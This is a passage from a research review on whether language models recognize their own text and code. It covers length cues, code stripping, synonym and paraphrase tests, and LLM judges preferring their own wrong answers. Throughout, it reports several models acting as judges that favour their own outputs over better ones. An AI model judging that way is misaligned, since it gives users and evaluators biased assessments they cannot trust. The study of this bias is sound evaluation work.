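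The researchers tried to remove differences in length by either using only texts that happened to be equally long or cutting all texts to the same number of characters. They cut both texts in a pair even when only one was too long, because a text that breaks off mid-sentence next to a complete one would be a new cue. Both methods gave similar results, and the researchers mostly used cutting because it left them with more texts.

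When the texts were cut to equal length, Llama largely lost its ability to distinguish its own texts from those of other chat models. It could still distinguish its own texts from human ones in all four collections. An earlier account of the experiments puts its accuracy at about 66–73%, lower than before the cut for most collections.

On DOLLY, accuracy against human writers rose when the texts were the same length. Llama tended to pick the longer text as its own, which had lowered its accuracy because the human answers there were usually longer. Removing a misleading cue can therefore raise a model's score even if the model is no better at recognizing its own style.

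Llama distinguishes its own writing from human writing better than from other models' writing, which Ackerman and Panickssery see as compatible with true self-recognition. Chat models go through similar training, so their outputs should be easy to tell from human writing and hard to tell from one another. But Llama would produce the same results if it recognized AI writing in general and nothing specific to its own.

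The researchers checked this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model from another developer. Sonnet received one human text and one by Llama and had to identify which came from "an AI model". It scored above chance on all four datasets, doing better than Llama on SAD, about as well on the news summaries and worse on DOLLY. Familiarity with human and AI writing may therefore be enough to pass these tests. Llama's lead on DOLLY is weak evidence that it relied on something beyond this familiarity.

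The base version of Llama3-8b could hardly separate the chat version's texts from human ones, even when asked which text came from an AI model. So the chat version probably learned to tell them apart in its later training. It may have learned its own style, or simply what a chat assistant sounds like.

### Two sets of figures for single texts

In the individual test, Ackerman and Panickssery compared the probability Llama assigned to "yes" after one of its own texts with the probability it assigned after a human text. Llama was correct if the probability was higher for its own text, so chance was 50%. It scored 57.2% on CNN, 61.0% on XSUM, 52.3% on DOLLY and 65.8% on SAD. The DOLLY result is consistent with guessing (p = 0.36).

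The earlier account gives higher scores, from 58% to 83%, and has Llama above chance on all four collections. It defines accuracy in the same way as the later paper, and neither explains the difference. The p-values in the paper offer a possible clue. For CNN, p is 0.004, which means that 57.2% is about 2.9 standard errors above 50%. One standard error is therefore about 2.5 percentage points, and since

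standard error = 50 / √n

for a score near 50%, n is about 400. The p-values for DOLLY and for the base model also fit 400 judgments. Both accounts mention at least 1,000 texts per collection, so the published figures may come from a smaller sample or from a different way of counting correct answers. The later, lower figures are the safer ones to use. They support a modest ability on three of the four collections.

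The researchers also tried giving Llama only the text. In the main test, it had seen the article and the writer's instructions as well, so it could compare the facts in a summary with those it would have chosen.

| Collection | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 40.6% |
| DOLLY | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Quora answers | not tested | 62.3% |

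Without context, Llama scored significantly below chance on XSUM. Something about its single-sentence summaries made them look less like its own writing than the human summaries did, and including the article and instructions apparently removed this effect. On CNN, the score without context was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The SAD result barely changed, so Llama didn't need the context there. Those continuations are about 400 tokens long, compared with fewer than 100 for the summaries, so they contain more stylistic cues. The Quora answers are about as long, but the study describes no step for removing lists or bold type from Llama's answers, so layout could account for some of the 62.3%.

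### How to strip a Python function

Barkhordar and Thapa removed several surface cues at once from the solutions to the 257 short Python problems in MBPP. Code is better suited to this than prose, because a program can change a function's appearance and then check that the function still works. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Delete docstrings and comments.
2. Delete type hints.
3. Rename parameters, local variables and nested functions to v0, v1, v2 and so on.
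4. Parse the code into a syntax tree, which represents its structure without its layout, and print it again from the tree. This gives all solutions the same spacing and line breaks.

The procedure keeps the names that the tests call, imported names, Python's built-in names and any text in quotation marks. A model's characteristic phrasing of error messages would therefore survive.

Their example is a function by GPT-5 that checks whether several tuples (fixed lists of values) all have the same length. The main changes are:

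| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `def get_equal(tuples_iterable):` | `def get_equal(v0):` |
| Docstring describing purpose, input and result | Deleted |
| `it = iter(tuples_iterable)` | `v1 = iter(v0)` |
| `first = next(it)` | `v2 = next(v1)` |
| Comment explaining the result for empty input | Deleted |
| `target_len = len(first)` | `v3 = len(v2)` |
| `for t in it:` | `for v4 in v1:` |
| `if len(t) != target_len:` | `if len(v4) != v3:` |

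Stripping doesn't change how GPT-5 solves the problem. It still takes the first tuple, handles empty input in a separate branch and compares the other tuples one by one. That takes eleven lines, while another programmer might collect all the lengths in a set and check in one line whether the set has more than one member. This is why GPT-5's stripped solutions remain longer than those of other models.

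| Model | Lines before | Lines after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.6 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7.3 | 6.1 |

For all five models, stripping did not change whether any solution passed its tests. The stripping program needed two corrections because one version left some names unchanged and another broke certain imports. After each fix, the researchers repeated the judgments on the affected code.

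### What happened to the scores

Barkhordar and Thapa repeated four of the paired self-recognition tests with the stripped code. The table shows how often each evaluator picked its own solution, followed by the scores of the best simple rule and a trained classifier on the stripped pairs.

| Evaluator and rival | Original code | Stripped code | Best rule, stripped | Classifier, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
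| GPT-5, Grok | 81.9% | 45.2% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| Claude Haiku, GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 84.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemini, GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek, GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 85.9% | 93.1% |

GPT-5's apparent ability to recognize its own code disappeared. Its solutions were still longer than Grok's in about 85% of the pairs, so length alone doesn't explain the original 81.9%. On the original code, GPT-5 had picked the longer solution 81% of the time. If it had kept doing so, its expected accuracy on the stripped code would be

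0.81 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.15 ≈ 72%

compared with the 45.2% it actually scored. Barkhordar and Thapa conclude that it had relied on the documentation that made its solutions longer, which agrees with its indifference to length when both solutions had docstrings. One complication is that the average gap between GPT-5 and Grok also shrank, from 10.9 lines to 4.2. GPT-5 might respond to length only when the difference is large.

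DeepSeek's score instead rose from 30.5% to 56.5%. It had been misidentifying GPT-5's documented code as its own, and without the documentation it mostly stopped. Stripping had removed a cue that misled it, as it had for Llama on DOLLY. The new score isn't significantly above chance, so the rise is no evidence that stripping revealed a hidden ability.

The researchers also repeated eight tests in which a judge had to find a named model's solution.

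| Judge | Pair | Author to find | Original code | Stripped code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku | 77.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 27.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Haiku, GPT-5 | Claude Haiku | 67.2% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.2% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.8% | 39.2% |
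| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 31.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiMo-V2-Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 41.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiMo-V2-Pro | MiMo-V2-Pro | 41.3% | 49.4% |

Ten of the twelve results on stripped code are between 43.6% and 57.8%, and none of these ten differs significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests. Scores that had been far above or below 50% moved toward it, as expected if surface cues had caused the deviations in both directions.

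A judge clearly beat every simple rule in only one test on original code. Removing the documentation, type hints and names eliminated most of that advantage and left the judge at 57.8%. That result would have counted as significant if this had been the only test (p = 0.02), so a small ability may remain.

### When length continued to mislead

Two results stayed significantly below chance, the clearer being Claude Haiku's 35.3% against GPT-5. Stripping removed the type hints that had helped separate the two models' code, but it made the difference in length more consistent. Claude Haiku's heavily documented solutions were longer than GPT-5's in 33% of the original pairs, but in only 16% after stripping.

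Claude Haiku still picked the longer solution 64.5% of the time. An evaluator that does this without regard to authorship would be right in

0.645 × 0.16 + 0.355 × 0.84 ≈ 40%

of pairs, which is not far from the actual 35.3%. So the models reacted differently to similar material. GPT-5 and DeepSeek no longer consistently picked the longer solution once the documentation was gone, while Claude Haiku did so about as often as before.

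The other exception is GPT-5.3-Codex, which correctly identified Opus's code 39.2% of the time after stripping. That is far closer to chance than its 7.8% on the original code, which was so low because it tended to mistakenly credit Opus with the documented solution. On stripped code, it attributed the longer solution to Opus in 60.5% of pairs, although Opus had written the longer one in only 27%. Barkhordar and Thapa point out that either a stereotype of the Claude family or a belief that Opus is the stronger model would produce this pattern.

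### What the classifier comparison can show

The trained classifier scored between 93% and 96% on stripped pairs that included a GPT-5 solution, so a language model that guessed on these pairs missed information that was still in the code. Stripping removed much of the information from other pairs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 65.4% on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and from 74.2% to 58.1% on Qwen and MiMo, so a language model that can't tell those stripped solutions apart has missed much less. With all five main models as candidates, the classifier's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 40.7%, where chance is 20%.

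The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, however. The classifier learned from labelled examples, and the researchers presumably trained it separately on the stripped code, so it could learn how GPT-5's code looks with all variables renamed. GPT-5 had no such examples and could rely only on what it had learned about ordinary code. A person who recognizes a friend's handwriting might likewise fail to recognize a typed letter from that friend without having studied others.

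### Claude Haiku's preference for its own code

Barkhordar and Thapa also investigated whether stripping affects self-preference. A model that rates its own solution as better may be right, so they compared its choices with those of other judges on the same pairs. GPT-5 showed no self-preference by this measure. It preferred its own code to DeepSeek's in 70.9% of pairs, and DeepSeek and Gemini preferred GPT-5's code about as often (71.8% and 70.5%).

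Claude Haiku did show some when the rival was DeepSeek. The table shows how often each judge preferred Claude Haiku's solution.

| Judge | Original code | Stripped code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini, as an outside judge | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek | 64.2% | 43.5% |

On the original code, Claude Haiku chose its own solution 11.8 percentage points more often than Gemini did. Correctness didn't explain the effect. On pairs in which both solutions passed their tests or both failed, the gap between Claude Haiku and DeepSeek as judges was 11.4 points, about the same as on all pairs.

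After stripping, the difference between Claude Haiku and Gemini was −1.1 points. All three judges chose Claude Haiku's code slightly less than half the time, so most of the code's appeal had come from its presentation. Claude Haiku seems to favor documented code more than the other judges do, whoever wrote it, and it showed no self-preference against Gemini, whose solutions also have docstrings.

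The 11.8 figure depends on the choice of outside judge, because Gemini has its own biases. Comparing the two authors with each other avoids this problem. Claude Haiku chose its own solution 11.0 points more often than DeepSeek did on the original code and 4.3 points more often on the stripped code. The second difference isn't significant, but a small self-preference could remain undetected with only 184 pairs.

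*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style more completely. In one experiment, the judges rated models' selections, so there was no model-written prose to recognize. Statistical analysis could detect a distinct pattern in each model's choices, but self-preference was not significant after the study accounted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored. The study suggests that the pattern was too weak for the judges to notice. This fits the code result, although the change of task might itself have reduced self-preference.

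### Lost cues or unfamiliar code

A score near chance on stripped code has at least two explanations. GPT-5 may have relied on docstrings, type hints and names, and had no other cues once they were removed. Or it may know how it structures a function but fail to recognize that structure when every variable has a name like v3. Few programmers or models write code like that, so neither solution would look like GPT-5's own work. The paired test has no option for "neither", so GPT-5's answers would be arbitrary.

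The two exceptions, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.3-Codex, still responded to length in the stripped code, so its unfamiliar appearance didn't turn every judgment into a guess. This counts against unfamiliarity as a complete explanation. But noticing which function is longer is easier than recognizing one's own way of solving a problem, and the renaming could interfere with that recognition without affecting judgments of length.

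Barkhordar and Thapa removed all the cues together, so their data can't separate these explanations. They suggest removing one at a time. If renaming the variables alone brought GPT-5 down to 50%, unfamiliar names would be the likely cause. If deleting only the docstrings had the same effect, GPT-5 had probably relied on documentation. Another approach would be to give every solution a docstring in the same format, which would reduce the difference between authors without making the code look strange.

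Repeating the individual test on stripped code could also help, but the researchers did not do this. With the original code, DeepSeek answered "yes" to some of its own solutions and some by other models. If it rejected nearly everything after stripping, that would suggest that stripped code doesn't look like its work. The test would be useless for GPT-5, which never answers "yes".

Stripping also made the two solutions identical in 7–11% of the pairs with GPT-5, and in 26–33% of those between Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Qwen and MiMo. Including identical pairs would pull any score towards 50%. For example, a judge that was right on 80% of the pairs that differ would score about 70% overall if a third of all pairs were identical. Barkhordar and Thapa avoided this by counting only pairs that still differed. The scores before and after stripping therefore cover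 somewhat different sets of problems, and the second set leaves out those on which the two models took the same approach.

The remaining samples are also too small to rule out a moderate ability to self-recognize. For the ten results near chance, the 95% confidence intervals extend up to 14 points from 50%. GPT-5.3-Codex's 57.8% on 223 pairs, for example, is compatible with a true accuracy of about 64%.

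Most of the original tests ran in March 2026 and the tests on stripped code in September, so a provider could have changed a model in between. The researchers repeated one of the original tests in September, with Claude Haiku judging against GPT-5, and got the same accuracy of 31.5%. They have no similar check for GPT-5 or DeepSeek. The problem doesn't affect the two tests with Gemini as the judge of named authors, or the comparison of Claude Haiku's self-preference, where both versions date from September.

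Grok 4 Fast was no longer available in September, which left DeepSeek as the only evaluator whose own code was terse. All the stripped solutions were also short Python functions. A program of several hundred lines involves many more structural choices, such as how to divide work among functions or handle errors, and a model might recognize its habits in them even without comments.

### The missing experiment on prose

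Searches of the preprint literature found no comparable experiment that strips Markdown from current models' ordinary prose answers and repeats the authorship question, though they could have missed tests published only on blogs or forums. St. Amand and colleagues tested many recent models on prose, but they describe no step for removing formatting and did not control for length. The controlled results for prose therefore come mainly from Llama3-8b-Instruct and other models from 2023 and 2024.

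A simple experiment could have a model judge the same pairs of answers three times: as written, with Markdown symbols removed, and with openers and closing offers also removed. Some of the structure survives deletion, so the researchers would also need rule baselines for the stripped texts, such as "choose the answer with more colons" or "choose the answer with more short lines". They could also compare the results with those for pairs of answers that never had any formatting.

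Existing results make it hard to predict how well a model would recognize its own prose after the formatting is stripped. Classifiers lose only about two percentage points on chat answers when researchers delete the special characters, because word choice still identifies the author, so a model that recognizes its own wording should do nearly as well on stripped prose. But a model may well fail to use information that remains in a text, as GPT-5 scored 45.2% on stripped code that a classifier could attribute with 93.9% accuracy.

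## Changing the words: synonyms, paraphrase and rewriting

After the layout of a text is removed, almost all of its words remain, and a trained classifier can usually tell from the words alone which chat model wrote it. To find out whether models use those words to recognize their own writing, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the meaning. The more they change, the harder it is to be sure that only the wording is different.

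### Two synonyms in a wrong answer

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make models fairer judges by making their own answers harder for them to recognize. Their five judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories and magazine articles of about 4,200 words, and briefly explained each choice. As a judge, it then saw the passage, the question, its own answer and another model's answer, and had to say which answer was correct without being told who had written them.

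QuALITY has an answer key, so the researchers could keep only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and dropped decisions that changed with the order. They focused on what they call harmful cases, where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right, so quality can't justify the judge picking its own. The stronger models picked their own answers more often in these cases. DeepSeek-V3 had a win rate of 73% against the other models by its own verdicts and 66% by the answer key.

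In separate conversations, the researchers asked the judges which of the two answers they had written. In the harmful cases, the judges' replies correlated with their preferences at r = 0.63, over 6,669 judgments. If both kinds of choice were evenly split between the two answers, they would match about 82% of the time at that correlation. Recognition doesn't have to be the cause, because a judge that still believes its wrong answer may, for that reason, both call it correct and claim to have written it.

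Mahbub and Feng then had Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, avoiding very common words and words from the question. They left the rival's answer unchanged. The judges then picked their own wrong answers less often. They also recognized their own answers less often, and this effect was larger for the stronger models. The researchers give exact figures for four additional judges. The table converts their accuracy scores into how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer.

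| Judge | Own wrong answer preferred, before and after | Own answer recognized, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2%, 66.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2%, 67.8% | 67.0%, 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7%, 68.6% | 76.2%, 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4%, 36.1% | 46.2%, 42.8% |

All eight figures fell, but the changes in recognition are small, at between 1 and 3 percentage points. They also don't match the changes in preference very well. Mistral's preference for its own wrong answers fell the most, by 6.7 points, although its recognition score fell by only 1.2. Mistral rarely claimed its own answers in the first place, yet it called them correct in nearly three quarters of the harmful cases. Whatever attracts Mistral to its own answers, it is apparently not a belief that it wrote them. (The recognition scores may cover more than the harmful cases, so the two columns are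 only roughly comparable.)

Mahbub and Feng took the idea for the synonym test from software that detects AI writing. A model tends to write words that it finds likely, so replacing a few of them usually makes the text less likely for that model. The drop is smaller for text by someone else, and some detectors use this difference to decide whether a particular model wrote a text. A judge might use the same difference. However, it could also favor text that it finds easy to predict without inferring who wrote it, and two unexpected words would weaken that preference too. The results for Mistral fit this second explanation better, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity explained little of Llama3-8b's answers about authorship.

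### Checking that the answers were still as good

The synonyms could also have lowered self-preference by making the judge's own answer worse. Mahbub and Feng checked this by giving the same original and altered pairs to judges that had written neither answer. The alterations changed these judges' preferences much less than those of the judge whose answer was altered. The researchers also used o3, an OpenAI model, as a stand-in for human readers, and it found little difference in quality.

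Finally, they hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions. Five people rated each pair without knowing which version was the original, giving 2,500 judgments. A statistical test showed no preference for either version. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be 50 / √2,500 = 1 percentage point, so a preference of more than about two points would probably have shown up. Five ratings of the same pair are not independent, so the true precision is somewhat lower.

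These checks make a general loss of quality an unlikely explanation. They don't distinguish recognition from familiarity, since either would make a judge more sensitive to changes in its own text than in someone else's.

Making a judge less attached to its own answers isn't always an improvement. Across all pairs with one right answer, including those where the judge's own was right, the synonyms raised accuracy for six of nine judges. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 points. Its own answer was the right one in 66% of its pairs, so a general shift away from its own answers would cost it more correct decisions than it gained. For example, if it became 5 points less likely to choose its own answer in every pair, its accuracy would change by

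0.34 × 5 − 0.66 × 5 = −1.6 points

### Code with the comments left in

Mahbub and Feng repeated the experiment on short Python problems, with Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B as judges and six other models as rivals. They again used only cases where the judge's solution was wrong and the rival's was right. A third model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rewrote solutions in a different style, such as by replacing a loop with a more compact expression. The researchers kept the original comments and discarded the 2% of rewritten programs whose output had changed.

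This nearly reverses Barkhordar and Thapa's procedure, which deleted comments and renamed variables but kept the code's structure. If the judges had relied only on comments, restyling should have made no difference.

Judges chose the correct solution more often in eight of the 12 combinations of judge and rival, and as often as before in the other four. Recognition fell in seven combinations, stayed the same in three and rose in two. However, the samples were small. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against Llama-3.2-1B went from 66.7% to 83.3%, which could be a change from four out of six to five out of six.

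One of the largest gains in accuracy came without any loss of recognition. When Llama-3.3-70B judged its code against GPT-3.5's, it chose the correct solution 22.7% of the time before restyling and 54.5% afterwards, while its recognition score went from 13.6% to 14.3%. The code results therefore support the idea that style affects a judge's preference, but they are weak evidence that recognition causes the effect.

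### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

Replacing two words with synonyms reduces recognition a little, but judges became better at identifying their own answer after paraphrasing their rival's. Mahbub and Feng used paraphrasing to try to remove every difference in style, so that both answers would be in the judge's own words. The judges also preferred their own answer more often in the harmful cases.

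The researchers' explanation is that a judge can pick out its own answer either by its style or by agreeing with what it says. Suppose a story ends with a woman leaving her village, and the question is why. The judge answered "to find her brother", and its rival correctly answered "to escape a debt". The rival's answer is still about the debt however the judge rewords it. If the judge would still give the brother as the reason, it can pick the answer that says so as its own.

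It isn't obvious that this would make recognition rise instead of merely preventing it from falling to 50%. A small calculation shows how it could. Let w be the share of pairs in which the judge goes by style, s its accuracy when it does so, and c its accuracy when it goes by agreement. Then

accuracy = w × s + (1 − w) × c

With made-up values of w = 0.4, s = 0.6 and c = 0.8, accuracy is 72%. If synonyms make style useless, s falls to 0.5 and accuracy to 68%. If a paraphrase removes so much of the difference in style that the judge always relies on agreement, accuracy rises to c, or 80%. The explanation can therefore account for both results if agreement is the better guide and the judge switches to it when the styles match.

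Mahbub and Feng compared the two influences by having the judge write an explanation for the rival's correct option and the rival write one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then chose between the option it had rejected, explained in its own style, and the option it had originally chosen, explained by the rival. The three stronger judges (DeepSeek-V3 and the two Llama 4 models) became more likely to choose the option they had explained, while the two weaker ones became more likely to stay with their original wrong option. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the stronger models recognize their own writing and prefer it even when it contradicts their earlier choice.

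The quality of the explanations could produce the same pattern. A strong model probably writes more convincing explanations than most of its rivals, so if it follows the better argument, it will often choose the option it explained itself. A weak model that judges the same way will tend to choose the option its rivals explained, because their explanations are probably better than its own. A later account of the experiment adds that strong judges still moved towards their own explanations when all the explanations came from strong models, but less so. Quality therefore seems to explain part of the effect.

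### What a paraphrase keeps and adds

The paraphrase experiment also depends on how well a paraphrase imitates the judge's normal writing. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) studied this by training classifiers to name the author of texts by humans and six language models, in seven genres including news, scientific abstracts and Yelp reviews. ChatGPT and other programs then paraphrased texts that the classifiers had not seen.

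Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.77 on the original texts. When the researchers counted the original author as the right answer, one paraphrase by ChatGPT lowered the score to 0.33, a relative loss of 57.1%. The loss was only 6.9% when they counted ChatGPT as the author, because the classifier mostly attributed the paraphrased texts to ChatGPT. A second and third paraphrase changed little. Google's PaLM 2 had a similar but weaker effect. With two programs built only for paraphrasing, the classifier's errors were spread more evenly over the candidate authors.

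Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the original author of over 91% of paraphrased chat answers. But it was trained on paraphrases, while Tripto and colleagues' classifiers were trained only on the original texts. A paraphrase can therefore look like the paraphraser's work to a reader who knows the paraphraser's usual style, but still contain enough traces of the original author for a classifier trained to find them.

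Paraphrasing therefore probably did move the rival's answer towards the judge's own style, as Mahbub and Feng intended, but the two answers could still be distinguishable. The judge wrote its own answer from the passage, whereas its paraphrase had to follow the order and choice of detail of a finished text. It was also rewording an argument for an option it considered wrong. If the paraphrase was vaguer or clumsier than the original, the judge would have a reason to prefer its own answer and, by the quality heuristic, to claim it as its own. The human ratings don't show whether this happened, because they compared original answers with synonym versions.

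### Other models' wrong answers

In harmful cases, the judge has already got the question wrong, so it may find wrong answers convincing whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of self-preference this explains. For each question that a judge had answered wrongly, they looked for another model that had also answered it wrongly. They then replaced the judge's answer with that model's answer and had the judge compare it with the same correct rival. The estimate of self-preference is the difference

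Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

They applied this to Mahbub and Feng's reading questions with three of the judges.

| Judge | Probability of picking its own wrong answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were less likely to pick their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Llama-4-Scout still favored its own, by 5.8 to 8.0 points depending on the rival, compared with the original 35.3%. Across nine data sets, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to poor judgment on hard questions.

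The recheck matches one of Mahbub and Feng's findings, that the weaker judges show no particular preference for their own answers. It did not include DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-4-Maverick as judges, so the strongest cases of self-preference remain unchecked. It also measured only preference, so it can't show whether Llama-4-Scout favors its answers because it recognizes them.

Replacing the judge's answer in this way could also help explain the paraphrase result. If a judge paraphrased the correct answer about the debt and then became more likely to pick another model's wrong answer about the brother, the paraphrase would have made the correct answer less convincing. Recognition could not be the reason, because neither the wrong answer nor the idea behind it came from the judge. If the increase appeared only when the wrong answer was the judge's own, Mahbub and Feng's explanation would be more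 plausible.

### Choices without any prose

Reworded text still contains the word choices of whoever reworded it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this problem by having models select ready-made sentences. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 useful story ingredients from a list of 200. Each ingredient was a single sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. A simple classifier identified the right model from its choices alone 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them.

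Some judges rated their own selections much higher than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own selections lower than other models'. After controlling for quality and harshness, the average self-preference was only 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. A different analysis that included them also found no significant self-preference, though individual judges varied considerably.

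Self-preference did not appear here, even though each model was rating choices it had considered useful, which suggests that agreement with content is not enough to produce it. Agreement may be a useful cue in tests with right answers but a poor one in open-ended writing. A judge can work out the answer to a reading question again and compare it with the two it is given, whereas a model that chooses 20 story ingredients makes a somewhat different selection each time, so it has no single answer to look for.

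In a second experiment, the judges saw a label that described a selection as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The label was false half of the time. Ratings were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges showed a difference in this direction. This supports one step in Mahbub and Feng's reasoning, that a judge would treat an answer differently if it believed it had written it. The result does not show whether judges form such beliefs from the wording of a text.

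The researchers also tested the labels on prose. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. Who actually wrote a proposal made no detectable difference to its ratings. But this isn't good evidence that rewriting prevents self-preference, because the researchers had paired proposals that received similar ratings in the unlabelled round. The matching would have removed most of any preference that judges had shown for their own proposals in that round.

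### Models that disguise their own writing

A model can also change its wording when it first writes a text. Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 25 computer science questions, once normally and once in a style that would not look like AI. For the second version, they asked for varied sentences, small imperfections and colloquial phrases. They also told the models to avoid their usual structure of titles followed by text, because that structure had often survived in earlier trials.

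In new conversations, the same models judged whether each text was by an AI or a human. They also judged 25 human texts from before 2020, taken from textbooks, research papers and teaching materials. The balanced accuracy in the table is the average of a model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on the human ones.

| Model | Own normal texts called AI | Own disguised texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Balanced accuracy, normal | Balanced accuracy, disguised |
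|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 56% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 84% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 84% | 36% |

GPT-4 seems to recognize its own disguised answers, but it called human texts AI just as often. Claude and Gemini called human texts AI more often than their own disguised answers. A rule such as "formal and well structured means AI" would lead a model to mistake formal textbook writing for AI text and its own chatty, disguised answers for human text. Burger and colleagues likewise conclude that the models relied on superficial markers of style.

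The disguise introduced a new habit. In the paper's printed example, about a method for searching sorted lists, all three models began their disguised answer with "Alright". Anyone who had seen a few disguised answers could have used that opener as a cue, but the models had no such examples when they judged the texts.

The study is small, with one judgment per text, and the model was asked whether an AI had written the text, not whether it had written the text itself. Results are mixed on whether models do better on their own texts in this kind of test. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025) reports that six models detected their own texts more accurately than those of other models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), none of 15 models got its best score on its own texts.

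### Finding someone else's sentences

Researchers can also alter only part of a text. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story, then had the same model or another one change a portion of it. The model that wrote the story then had to identify the changed portion. The experiment used six frontier models and 36,000 stories.

The models consistently did better than guessing, by a margin that depended on the story's author and editor. Some models' edits were much easier to find than others', and one model could be good at spotting another's edits without the reverse being true. Accuracy fell as stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

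This task gives the model an advantage that the usual tests don't, because most of the story is its own work. It has a long sample of the style and only needs to find the part that doesn't fit. It could do this equally well with a story it didn't write. An edit may also contradict the plot, so the model can find it without noticing any change in wording. Giving the same stories to a model that neither wrote nor edited them would show whether having written the story helps. Zhu and colleagues found differences between pairs of models, which suggests that style matters, but some models may also make edits that fit the plot less well.

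### Separating the wording from the answer

The synonym experiment is the best evidence so far that word choice influences these judgments, because it changes only two words and includes several quality checks. The measured effect on recognition is small, though, and the reading questions can't show how much recognition depends on wording overall. Every pair that Mahbub and Feng analyzed had one right and one wrong answer, so a judge could identify its own by choosing the answer it agreed with.

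They left out the pairs in which both answers were right. Both models chose the same option in those pairs, so the judge can't identify its own answer by agreeing with it. Researchers could ask the authorship question about these pairs three times: with the original explanations, after replacing two words with synonyms, and after the judge has paraphrased its rival's explanation. If word choice is the main cue, recognition should start above 50%, fall slightly with the synonyms and fall much further with the paraphrase. If the judges had been relying on agreement, recognition should be close to 50% each time.

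Even then, the explanations could differ in content. One model might justify the answer about the debt by quoting a letter from the lender, and the other by noting that the woman leaves at night. A paraphrase would keep that difference. If the judge still recognized its own answer, it might be using information about its own tendency to quote documents, or it might simply rate the letter as stronger evidence.

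## Fine-tuned models and internal activations

A prompted test scores only the answer a model gives. A model that fails may still compute something that separates its own texts from those by others, or it may need only a little training to learn the task. Researchers have investigated both possibilities by fine-tuning models on authorship questions and by examining their activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. The recognition they find with either method could still depend on surface cues.

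### What post-training adds

Ackerman and Panickssery also gave the individual test to the base version of Llama3-8b, which had no post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on the four collections, consistent with guessing, while the chat version beat chance on three of them.

The chat version also tended to pick the longer news summary as its own, while the base version tended to pick the shorter one. Cutting the texts to equal length therefore raised the base version's scores. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat version had learned from its own outputs during post-training.

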